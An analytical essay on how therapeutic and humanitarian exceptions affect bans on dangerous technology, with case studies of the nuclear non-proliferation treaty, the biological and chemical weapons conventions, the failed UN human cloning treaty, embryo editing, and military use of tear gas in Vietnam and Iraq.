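# Therapeutic and humanitarian carve-outs in bans on dangerous technology

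## Bans, exceptions and how to tell whether a ban has weakened

Governments ban some technologies because misuse could kill many people, or because they consider a particular use wrong in itself. The same technologies usually have other uses that few people want to ban. Vaccine researchers work with bacteria that could also be used in a weapon, and a cloned human embryo can yield cells for medicine but could also, in principle, develop into a child. Drafters often respond with a carve-out, which is a use or activity that the ban leaves lawful although it resembles what the ban forbids. Lawyers also call this an exception, and critics tend to call it a loophole.

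Sometimes one official speaks of both a bargain and a loophole in the same speech. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, and Article IV leaves them free to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with help from other members. In April 2004 the American ambassador Jackie Sanders told a meeting of the treaty's members that this exchange was the "central bargain" of the NPT. Later in the same remarks, she backed a plan to "close the loophole in the Treaty" through which states such as Iran could seek bomb material while claiming peaceful aims (U.S. Department of State, *Bush Proposes Limiting Nuclear Reprocessing Facilities*, 2004). President Bush had used the word "loophole" two months earlier in *The President's Radio Address* (2004). The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, wrote that the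 president's plan conflicted with the treaty's key bargain.

One can think that a treaty needed its exception and also that the exception was too wide, so Sanders was not quite contradicting herself. The plan would have kept civilian reactors lawful but confined enrichment and reprocessing, which can make either reactor fuel or the core of a bomb, to compliant states that already had working plants. It promised all other states fuel at a reasonable price. By Sanders's account, more than 170 members had never sought such plants.

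The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Atoms for Peace, the American initiative of 1953 that spread civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Vermeer's RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024). Vermeer also quotes the judgement that the initiative produced many of the most important parts of the present system against proliferation. He wrote for AI policymakers, who face the same choice when they decide whether a rule that keeps a dangerous capability from the public should still let vetted researchers use it.

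### Four forms of carve-out

International lawyers sort these devices finely. Viñuales (2016), in *Seven Ways of Escaping a Rule*, separates seven legal techniques for taking a situation out of a rule's reach, and "carve-out" is the name of only one of them. Policy debate uses the word more loosely. For the question of whether a ban weakens, four forms matter:

1. A narrower definition of what the ban covers. Example: a law forbids creating a cloned child, so a cloned embryo that never enters a womb falls outside it.
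2. A purpose test, which makes the same activity lawful or unlawful according to what it is for. Example: the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) lets a laboratory keep anthrax for vaccine work and forbids it to keep the same anthrax for a weapon.
3. A case-by-case licence. Example: the British fertility regulator approves mitochondrial donation, an IVF technique that combines the parents' nuclear DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria, one case at a time.
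4. An exception limited in time or quantity. Example: the BWC gave its members nine months to destroy their existing stocks or turn them to peaceful use.

Real rules mix these. The British licence includes a purpose test, serving only parents who want a genetically related child free of serious disease, and the National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) lists long-term follow-up of the children among its other conditions. The BWC restricts germs by type and quantity as well as by purpose. Exceptions with time limits can still be used often. Pelc (2016), in *Making and Bending International Rules*, compares the permanent exceptions in world trade law, under which a country could keep out toys with lead paint indefinitely, with clauses that give temporary relief from economic shocks. Countries invoke the temporary ones far more often.

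Whether a carve-out is written as an exception or as part of the ban's definition may affect who has to prove what. Luis Duarte d'Almeida argues this in *Allowing for Exceptions*, and Frederick Schauer finds the argument convincing in his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Schauer discusses two rules that seem to forbid the same thing, "Keep off the grass, unless authorized" and "No unauthorized entry onto the grass". On d'Almeida's view, the person enforcing a rule must show that it covers the conduct, while anyone relying on an exception must show that the exception applies. A narrower definition would therefore favour the accused, because the accuser has to show that the conduct falls inside the ban. A licence puts the burden on the applicant before the conduct takes place.

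Henckels (2020) argues in *Permission to Act* that exceptions in trade and investment treaties are permissions rather than defences. On this view, they limit what the treaty commands, so a state acting within one has no breach to excuse, and a tribunal should ask at the outset whether an exception applies.

The disagreement matters in practice for the BWC. Its first article, reproduced in the *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, forbids members to make or keep any germ or toxin whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Purpose is therefore part of the definition of what is banned. On d'Almeida's reading, an accuser would have to prove that no justification exists, which is very hard to do from outside a laboratory. The word "justification", however, suggests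 that the holder ought to have one ready.

### Cloning, embryo editing and dual use

Cloning by nuclear transfer starts with an unfertilised egg. A scientist removes the egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all of its DNA, and puts in the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell, from an existing person or animal. An electrical pulse or a chemical then prompts the egg to divide as if a sperm had fertilised it. After five or six days it has become a hollow ball of perhaps a hundred or two hundred cells, whose nuclear genome matches that of the donor of the body cell. (A small amount of DNA outside the nucleus, in the mitochondria, comes from the egg.)

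Up to this point, the procedure is the same whatever the scientist's aim. In therapeutic cloning, also called research cloning, the laboratory either takes stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it, or studies it in some other way. No pregnancy follows. In reproductive cloning, a doctor transfers the embryo to a womb to create a child. Reproductive cloning produced Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996.

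Genome editing changes a DNA sequence inside a living cell, most often with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place and leaves the cell to repair the cut. The law treats edits differently depending on which cells receive them. When doctors edit a patient's blood cells, the change passes to the cells that descend from them but not to the patient's children. An edit to a newly fertilised egg passes into almost every cell of the person who grows from it, including the cells that later make eggs or sperm, so that person's children can inherit it. Heritable genome editing means editing eggs, sperm or embryos that someone then uses to start a pregnancy. It does not include editing embryos that a laboratory studies and then discards.

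The National Academies note that regulators built the rules for gene therapy around an existing patient, who can be told the risks and consent to them, and that heritable editing has no such patient. It offers prospective parents a way to have a child without passing on a disease. Its harms and benefits may extend to that child's descendants, and some effects may not be apparent for generations.

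In both cloning and embryo editing, the step that most alarms lawmakers is the transfer of an embryo to a womb, a visible medical act where a drafter can draw the line. A ban on biological weapons has no equally convenient place for a line, because biological research is dual use, meaning that the same materials, skills and tools can serve beneficial or harmful ends. A vaccine developer and a weapons maker may both need to grow a dangerous microbe, purify it and test its effects on animals, using much the same equipment. NTI, an American security organisation, points out that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons.

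Knowledge can also have both protective and harmful uses. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended that two scientific journals withhold the methods from papers by Yoshihiro Kawaoka and Ron Fouchier, whose experiments had shown that the H5N1 bird flu virus could spread between mammals. Health officials could use the findings to recognise a dangerous strain, and an attacker could use them to build one. According to NTI, the board changed its mind three months later and accepted Kawaoka's paper in full and a revised version of Fouchier's.

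### Five measures of a ban's strength

Political scientists disagree about how to measure the strength of an international norm. Some look at its legal form, others at compliance or at how far states endorse it in their statements. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) reports that these approaches have often led to competing conclusions. A single score for a ban would hide that problem, so it is safer to ask five questions and answer each separately.

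One test of a ban is whether states adopted it. This is easy to overlook because bans that failed in negotiations leave no treaty to study. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) passed this test easily. The UN General Assembly approved its text in December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention (Tuzmukhamedov 2021).

Whether those bound by a ban obey it is a separate question from whether anyone could detect a breach, because an undetected violation looks exactly like compliance. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins to its allies for use in Laos and Cambodia. Two UN expert groups went to the region but reached no conclusion, in part, NTI suggests, because investigators need to arrive quickly and reach the sites and the victims. The BWC has no inspectors, while the NPT relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff check civilian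 nuclear sites. A clean record under the NPT is therefore better evidence of compliance than a clean record under the BWC.

One measure of whether a ban has weakened is whether its scope has shrunk. Its current scope must be compared with what it covered at adoption, because otherwise every carve-out would count as erosion by definition. Scope can also widen, as it did when members of the BWC declared in 1996 that using biological weapons would violate the convention, although Article I expressly bans only making and keeping them.

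One way to tell whether a ban has weakened is to check whether states and scientists still accept it. Governments show this in what they say and in how they react when somebody else breaks the rule. Scientists' acceptance matters, at least with cloning and embryo editing, because they could carry out the forbidden act and would often be the first to hear that a colleague had.

A carve-out erodes a ban when it leaves the ban with narrower scope, lower compliance or less acceptance than it would otherwise have had. The reliability of compliance estimates depends on how well violations can be detected. Adoption comes before all of these, because a ban that nobody joins cannot erode.

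In theory, carve-outs are likely to raise some of these measures and lower others. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares treaty flexibility to an insurance policy. Governments sign more readily, and accept more demanding rules, when they can adjust their obligations if the deal turns out badly. But if adjusting is too easy, states will do it whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners, expecting this, will put less effort into complying themselves. If it is too hard, the negotiators may never reach agreement, or the parties may break the rules outright once compliance becomes more burdensome.

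Most of the research that Helfer reviews concerns clauses for leaving a treaty or suspending its duties. Unlike leaving, using a carve-out can go unannounced. A state that quits the BWC must give three months' notice and explain to the other members and the UN Security Council which extraordinary events led it to leave, but the treaty's text does not require a state to tell anyone that it holds anthrax for peaceful purposes. Helfer's worry about opportunism probably applies with more force to carve-outs, since other members cannot easily see when a state is abusing one.

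### Whether the carve-out caused the harm

When a country joins a ban and uses an exception as cover for breaking it, the violation alone does not show that the exception is to blame, though it may be. One also has to know what the country would have done if the exception had never existed.

Sanders said in 2004 that several members of the NPT had sought enrichment or reprocessing plants over the previous fifteen years to support weapons programmes. Article IV, the treaty's peaceful-use clause, may not have been the cause. In the same address in which he complained of the loophole, Bush mentioned another source of supply. A.Q. Khan, the former head of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, had run a black-market network that sold nuclear technology and know-how to Iran and North Korea. Khan's customers could have bought from the network even if the NPT had contained no peaceful-use clause.

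Article IV could still have done damage by making breaches harder to prove. When a treaty permits civilian enrichment, inspectors who discover an enrichment plant must still establish what it is for. If the treaty banned all enrichment, the plant itself would prove a breach. This charge against Article IV is more plausible than the charge that it made states want to commit breaches.

Another comparison is with a world in which the treaty had no Article IV and fewer countries joined. President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 nations might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By Vermeer's count, only ten states have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. That is encouraging for the treaty as a whole, but a forecast is weak evidence of what would have happened without it. American security guarantees to allies and the cost of a bomb may also explain part of the gap.

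The BWC raises the same difficulty. NTI attributes past "blatant violations" to the lack of a body to implement the treaty. If so, a ban with no peaceful-purposes clause and no inspectors might have been violated just as badly. The useful comparison would then be with a treaty that has both the clause and inspectors.

Nobody can observe how the same treaty would have fared without its exception, so the evidence has to be indirect. Negotiating records can show whether states would have signed without the exception. The details of a violation can show whether the violator needed the exception as cover or could have hidden the work just as well at a military site. Sometimes two bans, or two countries' laws, are very similar except in their carve-outs, and comparing them is about as close to an experiment as this subject allows. Good outcomes call for the same caution, because a ban that has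 an exception and has lasted fifty years might have lasted without it.

### Three main cases

There is no binding worldwide ban on human cloning. Negotiations at the United Nations over a treaty ended in March 2005 with a non-binding declaration. National laws govern cloning, and they differ on whether scientists may clone embryos for research.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It binds 189 states, according to UNODA's 2026 figures, and four others have signed but not ratified it.

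Heritable genome editing also falls mainly under national law, and no worldwide treaty covers it. In 2020 the National Academies reported that dozens of countries prohibited it by law, including many European countries and the United States, where federal budget provisions prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application for clinical use.

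## The UN cloning treaty that failed over an exception

In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a treaty banning human reproductive cloning. They deliberately left the hardest question, therapeutic cloning, to each government, though both had already prohibited it at home. According to *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, a history by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, the two governments thought that a ban on all cloning could never win enough support to become a treaty. They expected that a ban on reproductive cloning could, and that it would give the UN a structure for taking up harder subjects later.

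France and Germany were right that no delegation wanted cloned babies, as the British ambassador was still pointing out three years later. But by early 2002 the United States was lobbying against the Franco-German plan because it did not ban therapeutic cloning, and by autumn about 40 countries wanted a treaty that banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning. Early in 2003 the Bundestag also told the German government to change its position. Germany had some of the world's strictest embryo laws, and many members disliked seeing it promote a treaty that seemed to tolerate therapeutic cloning elsewhere.

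### A total ban and a partial ban

By autumn 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee, in which every member state has a seat, was considering two rival draft resolutions on what sort of treaty negotiators should write.

Costa Rica's draft called for a ban on all human cloning. It had 45 sponsors in 2003, including the United States, and 62 a year later, according to Costa Rica's ambassador in Catholic News Agency's *Vatican says no to cloning at UN assembly*. The draft's carve-outs let scientists clone DNA, tissues, organs, plants and animals, as long as they made no human embryo.

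Belgium's draft, which went from 14 sponsors to 22, would have required states to prohibit reproductive cloning, with no reservations allowed. For therapeutic cloning, they could choose between a ban, a moratorium and strict regulation. A country could therefore have signed the treaty and still banned all cloning on its own territory. Singapore's delegate observed that the opposite of Costa Rica's text would have been a treaty forcing every country to allow therapeutic cloning, and nobody had proposed that.

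The American delegate, who supported the total ban, said that a treaty separating the two uses would in effect authorise people to create human embryos in order to destroy them, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 12th meeting* (2005). The objection has some force, because if the law lets a laboratory make a cloned embryo but forbids anyone to transfer it to a womb, the embryo can lawfully only be destroyed. A government that regards the embryo as a human being would consider such a treaty worse than an incomplete one.

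Supporters of a total ban also doubted that anyone could enforce a partial one. The Philippines argued that therapeutic cloning would perfect the technique needed to clone babies, and that once laboratories held millions of cloned embryos, no regulation could keep every one of them out of a womb. The Vatican's observer added that a cloned embryo looks just like one from ordinary IVF. Several delegates, including those of Kenya and Nigeria, feared that poor women would be exploited to meet the demand for eggs.

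Britain replied that it already had a law of the kind its opponents called impossible. Its researchers needed a licence for any work on embryos and could not keep an embryo beyond 14 days. It also said that a national stem cell bank would reduce the need for eggs, because laboratories could share cells instead of needing a new embryo for each patient. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 11th meeting* (2005) includes these arguments and the medical case for therapeutic cloning. South Korea's delegate said that cells from cloned embryos could grow into replacement tissue without immune rejection, and the British ambassador said that laboratories could use cells carrying a particular disease to test drugs. Opponents answered that adult stem cells were already helping patients and embryonic ones had helped none. Both sides were largely arguing about a technique that did not yet exist,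 since scientists first carried out therapeutic cloning in humans in 2013, as Langlois notes in *The global governance of human cloning* (2017).

Belgium's best argument was that a total ban would drive away the states doing cloning research, which were also the states with the skill to clone a baby. Britain, for example, announced that it would neither help negotiate such a treaty nor sign it. Kenya was content for states that felt strongly to stay out.

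### From a treaty to a declaration

According to the Center for Genetics and Society, supporters of the total ban believed in November 2003 that they had the votes to open negotiations on their own terms. Before they could do so, Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the whole subject for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. The roll call in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning of Human Beings* shows that Britain and China, which wanted to protect their research, voted for delay alongside France and Germany, which opposed therapeutic cloning but saw no use in a treaty that countries were divided over.

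The Assembly later shortened the delay to one year, and in October 2004 delegates repeated the same arguments. China agreed that the treaty could include rules for therapeutic cloning rather than omit it, which its delegate called a major concession. Singapore blamed the deadlock on an "all-or-nothing attitude" among supporters of a total ban (United Nations (2004)). BioNews' *UN sidesteps international cloning ban* reported that South Korea suggested waiting another year for a scientific conference, and that delegates then postponed their decision until after the American presidential election.

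On 19 November the committee gave up on a treaty. Italy had proposed a non-binding declaration, and a working group met in February 2005 to finish the text. The committee approved it on 18 February by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 8 March by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Germany voted in favour, but its delegate had remarked after the committee vote that fewer than half of the UN's members supported the text. The 84 votes in March were still less than half of the 191 members.

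Countries' votes on the declaration did not reliably match their domestic laws. Canada and Norway both voted against it even though they prohibited all cloning. Norway had backed Costa Rica's treaty but saw no merit in a text without legal force.

### "Inasmuch as"

In the declaration's central sentence, the Assembly called on states to ban "all forms of human cloning inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with the protection of human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which would make the phrase a reason for banning all cloning. It can also mean "to the extent that", which would make the phrase a carve-out that each government defines for itself. A government that sees no offence to dignity in a cloned embryo in a dish could then permit one.

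The words "all forms" support reading the text as a total ban, since anyone who wanted to exempt some forms would have had little reason to write "all". The drafting history supports the same reading, though less firmly. Belgium had proposed a sentence that asked states to prohibit reproductive cloning outright and other forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". In that version the phrase was almost certainly a condition, since there would otherwise have been no point in separating the two. The committee rejected the amendment by 55 votes to 52, with 42 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005).

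A narrow majority refused to state the exception clearly, but some states that voted for the final declaration may not have thought the exception was gone. Russia voted for the declaration and then said it hoped states would leave room for therapeutic cloning. Switzerland and Liechtenstein, which had sponsored Belgium's partial ban in 2003, also voted yes.

Each side then interpreted or disregarded the declaration to suit its own position. The American delegate welcomed it as a call to prohibit all human cloning, and a campaign group hailed "a historic pro-life victory" in C-Fam's *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms of Human Cloning*. Britain and China voted against the declaration because others could read it as calling for a total ban. South Korea also voted no, but one of its health officials considered the language vague enough to let embryo research continue, BioNews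 reported. South Korea's delegate had already pointed out that the text also protects "human life" without specifying when it begins.

After four years of talks, the UN had a compromise text that was less definite about reproductive cloning than the proposal it started with. If "inasmuch as" sets a condition, the condition applies to reproductive cloning too, which both treaty drafts would have banned outright. Venezuela voted no partly because, it complained, the text did not clearly ban all reproductive cloning. The risk that the text would be read as allowing some reproductive cloning was probably small. Belgium won an amendment adding a reminder to the preamble that reproductive cloning is contrary to human dignity.

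### How a shared aim can produce no treaty

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen among governments that all want the same core prohibition. Suppose 100 states are negotiating a treaty that needs at least 80 of them to join. (The UN has no such rule. The threshold stands in for the legal committee's habit of deciding by consensus.) Every state values a ban on cloned babies at 2 points. Forty states strongly oppose therapeutic cloning and would lose 3 points if the treaty left it lawful. Thirty want the research and would lose 3 points if the treaty forbade it. The other thirty are indifferent. Having no treaty is worth 0 points to every state.

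| Group | States | Total ban | Partial ban | No treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed to therapeutic cloning | 40 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| In favour of therapeutic cloning | 30 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Indifferent to it | 30 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| States willing to join | | 70 | 60 | |

A state joins a treaty if it prefers that treaty to no treaty. Seventy states would join the total ban and sixty would join the partial ban, so both fail, even though all 100 want cloned babies banned. Across all the states, the total ban scores 110 points and the partial ban 80, so either would also have scored higher than no treaty.

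The result depends on the disputed part (3 points) outweighing the shared part (2 points). If a cloned birth seemed close and the core ban were worth 4 points to everyone, each −1 in the table would become 1, and all 100 states would accept either text. They would still argue about which to adopt, but they would end up with a treaty. Most governments at the UN did not see the danger as so pressing, even though a few scientists had announced plans to clone a child. South Korea's delegate thought the failures in animal cloning made success in humans virtually impossible.

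With the original numbers, the partial ban would reach 80 if 20 of its 40 opponents stopped regarding a permission as an endorsement. The total ban would need only 10 of the 30 research states to give up their research. The total ban therefore looks closer to success, and it did have more sponsors. But these counts leave out Belgium's point about laboratories. A treaty with 70 members is of limited use if the 30 states outside it include most of the countries able to do what it forbids.

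It is unclear whether governments really preferred no treaty to the other side's text. The American delegate called a partial ban unacceptable and the British ambassador promised to stay out of a total one, but these threats may have been bargaining tactics, and nobody tested them. Neither draft treaty ever came to a vote on its merits. Some supporters of the total ban may also have been holding out for a better treaty later because they expected more countries to come over to their side, but no such treaty followed.

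An exception need not divide negotiators like this. The same Assembly had approved the BWC, peaceful-purposes clause included, without a single vote against.

### Congress and Parliament

The American government sought a total ban at the UN but could not get one at home. In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted by 265 to 162 to outlaw both kinds of cloning, after rejecting a substitute that would have kept therapeutic cloning legal. It passed a similar bill in February 2003, by 241 to 155. In the Senate, Sam Brownback of Kansas sponsored a matching total ban, while Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, and Orrin Hatch, a Republican opponent of abortion, backed a rival bill against reproductive cloning alone. A minority of senators can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 members vote to end debate. Neither side could find 60 votes, and neither bill became law.

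The outcome was worse for opponents of therapeutic cloning than the partial ban they had refused. The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to their cause, complained that the United States had no ban on human cloning of any kind and no limits on privately funded embryo research. A partial ban would at least have outlawed cloning babies. For anyone who mainly wanted to protect embryos, though, it would have saved none and put Congress on record as accepting their destruction.

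Britain took less than three weeks to pass its partial ban. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the country's 1990 embryo research law, because that law defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. This left reproductive cloning without a clear legal barrier. Parliament responded with the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which became law on 4 December. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. It did not cover therapeutic cloning, which had no regulator until an appeal court reversed the ruling in January 2002 and brought the research back under the licensing system.

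Britain had two advantages. It had licensed embryo research for a decade, so members of Parliament could vote against cloned babies without approving the destruction of embryos for the first time. Parliament also needed only a simple majority. In the numerical example, if 51 states could decide for everyone, either text would win a vote against having no treaty, and the outcome would depend on which text came to a vote first. The losing side would still be bound. A parliament can bind a minority of its members in this way, but the UN cannot make Britain or the United States sign a treaty.

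### UNESCO tries again

UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, reopened the subject in 2008, after a UN University report on whether human reproductive cloning was inevitable. UNESCO has two bioethics committees, one of independent experts and one of governments. According to Langlois, who sat in on several of the committees' meetings, the experts wavered. Their working group recommended a binding treaty against reproductive cloning in 2008, decided in 2009 that a treaty would be premature, and in 2010 returned to the idea of a treaty or a moratorium.

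Many governments did not want to repeat the dispute. At a joint meeting in 2010, the American delegation asked why a treaty was "back on the table", and Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were. One expert asked why they considered a treaty premature in 2010 when they had considered it timely in 2001. Some developing countries wanted a treaty because they had no cloning laws of their own and could have based them on an international text.

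In 2011 the working group proposed much the same compromise as Belgium had: a binding ban or moratorium on reproductive cloning, with therapeutic cloning left to national law. By then even the ban on reproductive cloning had lost some support among the experts, and a few doubted one of the main ethical arguments for it. The committee did not adopt the statement. Some members wanted a vote, but the chair refused because the committee had always worked by consensus, and UNESCO dropped the matter.

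The chair thought agreement would never be possible, because the dispute was ultimately about the moral status of the early embryo. Langlois puts more of the blame on procedure. A strict consensus rule gave every member a veto, and the experts' public session on cloning in 2011 lasted little more than an hour. Later events partly support this view. UNESCO allowed more time for discussion from 2014, and in 2015 the experts again recommended a binding ban on reproductive cloning. This time the government committee called the recommendations "pertinent and timely". But the United States had left that committee by then, so better procedure may not be the only reason for the change. No drafting followed, and the experts' work programme for 2016 and 2017 did not mention cloning.

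## Simple bans and the tear gas exception in the chemical weapons ban

Supporters of a total cloning ban said nobody could enforce a partial one. The American economist Thomas Schelling made a similar case about weapons, using the history of poison gas. Both sides used gas heavily in the First World War. In the Second, the major powers had huge stocks of it but hardly used it against each other, even while they bombed each other's cities.

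### "No gas" and "some gas"

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) treated this restraint as a largely tacit agreement between enemies, and thought that "no gas" was almost the only rule they could have settled on without talking. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Each side would rather fight without gas than have both sides use it.
2. No court can make either side hold back, so each does so only while it expects the other to.
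3. The two sides cannot negotiate properly in the middle of a war, so each has to guess which limit the other will observe.
4. They will probably guess the same limit only if it differs from the alternatives in kind and not just in degree. "No gas" does. "Some gas" could mean gas only against soldiers, gas only in defence or gas only after a warning, and nothing singles out one of these.
5. If they fail to settle on a limit at the first attempt, they may not get another chance.

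A carve-out weakens premise 4. Once some gas is lawful, an army has to decide how much to use, where and against whom, and its enemy has to recognise the same boundary while under fire. Schelling made the same point about nuclear weapons in a later book, *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). He asks why, if ten nuclear weapons are acceptable, eleven would not be, and argues that after the first exceptional target, a second will seem almost as compelling.

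Schelling accepted that other limits might have made sense, and that many would have been fairer to both sides than "no gas".

The argument also depends heavily on premise 3. Governments that write a treaty in peacetime can settle details that enemies could never work out by guessing. Schelling's example is the Red Cross code on prisoners and hospitals, which even specified how to mark a hospital roof. Countries in the Second World War followed it to a remarkable extent. An exception should therefore do the most harm when soldiers cannot tell a permitted use from a forbidden one.

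### What happened to other weapons bans

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, studied attempts to restrict weapons from the medieval crossbow to the cluster bomb. They wanted lessons for military AI, where "no AI" would be a much vaguer rule than "no gas". Complete bans usually worked better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. The bans on exploding bullets, blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines have largely held. Governments also tried to limit which targets submarines and bombers could attack, but in wartime they attacked the forbidden ones.

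This fits Schelling's argument, but submarines and bombers were also far more useful than exploding bullets. Scharre and Lamberth say military value has the most influence on whether states want a ban. They attribute states' restraint in using gas during the Second World War mainly to the knowledge that it would bring retaliation without changing the outcome. Simple bans may have lasted partly because they covered weapons that armies could do without.

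Some of the successful bans are also less simple than they look. The treaties on mines and cluster munitions forbid use "under any circumstances" but put their exceptions into the definitions of the weapons. The laser ban covers lasers designed to blind permanently and leaves armies free to dazzle an enemy temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth think this narrowness helped the ban, because armies could get a similar effect lawfully. American and Soviet negotiators agreed to very complicated limits on missiles, but those treaties had only two parties and applied mostly in peacetime.

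Germany would probably have used gas in 1915 even without the loophole in the first modern ban on it. In 1899 European governments banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand, and Germany answered protests by pointing out that the ban covered only projectiles. But Germany had already fired shells full of chemical irritants at British and Russian troops, with little effect. Before long both sides were firing gas shells.

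### Disputes over validity and over application

Research on international norms gives a reason to worry less about exceptions. In *Things we lost in the fire* (2013), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish disputes about whether a norm is valid from those about whether it applies to a particular situation. A government that calls poison gas a legitimate weapon disputes the norm's validity, while one that says tear gas is not poison gas accepts the norm in doing so and disputes only whether it applies.

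*International Norm Disputes* (2023) compares six cases, including the prohibition of torture, the moratorium on commercial whaling and the old slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their validity. They tended to stay robust when challengers disputed how they applied, unless that dispute became permanent. Carve-outs mostly produce disputes over application, so on this theory they are tolerable if the members eventually settle where the boundary lies.

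### Tear gas in Vietnam

Tear gas is the most common riot-control agent, a type of chemical that irritates or disables people for a short time. The humanitarian case for using it in war is that a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy, so it seems odd to forbid making the enemy's eyes burn. In March 1965 the American secretaries of state and defence justified its use in Vietnam by saying that police forces around the world also used it.

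The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" in war. Most of its members thought "other" included tear gas. Britain, Australia and Portugal came to disagree, as did the United States, which had not joined the protocol but said it complied with its terms.

Longuet (2016), in *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities*, explains why the same gas is more dangerous in a war than in a street. Toxicologists calculate a dose by multiplying the concentration of a gas in the air by the minutes a person breathes it:

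dose (mg·min/m³) = concentration (mg/m³) × time (min)

CS, the most familiar tear gas, disables people at a dose of 10 or less. The dose that would kill half of those exposed is between 25,000 and 60,000, so the safety margin is at least 2,500-fold. The lethal dose of the nerve agent sarin is only twice the disabling dose.

That margin protects demonstrators, who can run away from the cloud. But American troops in Vietnam put CS into tunnels and bunkers whose size they did not know. Wil Verwey, a legal scholar whom Longuet cites, calculated that one grenade in a shelter of ten cubic metres would deliver a dose of 25,000 in under two minutes. A doctor in Vietnam treated twenty to thirty people after heavy exposure to CS, and half of them died. American forces also loaded CS into artillery shells and into bombs that each held 36 kilograms.

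"Less lethal" is therefore a matter of degree, the kind of boundary Schelling distrusted. Longuet describes two ways in which the use of tear gas might escalate. An army may find lethal gas easier to use once it has used tear gas. Irritant gases came before lethal ones in Ethiopia in the 1930s, in China from 1937, in Yemen in the 1960s and in the Iran–Iraq war. Or the enemy may mistake tear gas for something worse and retaliate. The political scientist Richard Price said that soldiers on a battlefield will not "sit around testing what kind of gas it is". Even governments away from the battlefield can be unsure. In January 2013 a leaked American cable said that Syrian forces had used a hallucinogenic agent in Homs, and the next day Washington said it was a riot-control agent.

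The four wars are weaker evidence than the risk of mistaken retaliation. An army that intends to use gas may start with the mildest kind, and China had no chemical weapons to deter Japan. American forces used CS in Vietnam for years without moving on to mustard or nerve gas.

### The line between policing and war

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Its members may use riot-control agents for law enforcement but not "as a method of warfare". They must declare which types they hold, and 138 had done so by the end of 2015.

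This rule is a purpose test, like the one in the BWC. It separates policing from war, so between two armies the rule is again "no gas". The American position in Vietnam had instead separated milder gases from deadlier ones. Under the convention, governments may gas rioters but not enemy soldiers. Scharre and Lamberth call this perverse, but it makes sense on Schelling's argument, because soldiers need a rule that their enemy can recognise, and rioters are very unlikely to respond with nerve gas.

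The new boundary is clear in trench warfare and at a street protest, but much less clear when an army occupies a country or fights insurgents there. In a 1975 order, President Ford renounced the first use of riot-control agents in war with four exceptions: riots in areas under American control, attackers hiding behind civilians, rescues of aircrews and escaping prisoners, and the protection of convoys behind the lines. When the Senate approved the convention, it insisted that this order stay in force.

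Longuet accepts the exception for riots but thinks that using gas against attackers among civilians, or against troops hunting a downed crew, would break the convention. Ballard, in *Convention in Peril*, reads the exception more narrowly, arguing that a state's police powers end at its own border unless the UN says otherwise. That would rule out the tear gas that coalition troops used on rioting prisoners near Mosul in 2007. Britain, the main American ally in Iraq, regarded the use of riot-control agents there as a forbidden method of warfare.

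This dispute over application has lasted about fifty years and looks permanent. But the United States has been more cautious in practice than in its legal claims. In 2003, President Bush authorised riot-control agents in Iraq only for the situations in Ford's order, and American troops had none when they attacked Fallujah the following year.

### Hue and Fallujah

In *The Dark Side of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Mannina (2021) argues that this caution led to deaths because troops without tear gas used explosives instead. In the battle for the Vietnamese city of Hue in 1968, marines fired CS, a tear gas, into fortified buildings before assaulting them and threw CS grenades into places where civilians might be sheltering. In Fallujah, American forces relied on tanks, artillery and air strikes. Some soldiers also described using white phosphorus, which burns and gives off toxic smoke,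 to drive insurgents into the open.

| | Hue, 1968 | Fallujah, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians in the city | 140,000 | 30,000–50,000 |
| Civilians killed by the fighting | 944–1,200 | about 800 |
| Deaths per 1,000 civilians | 7–9 | 16–26 |
| Length of the main battle | 25 days | 6 days |
| Air support sorties | 85 | 386 |

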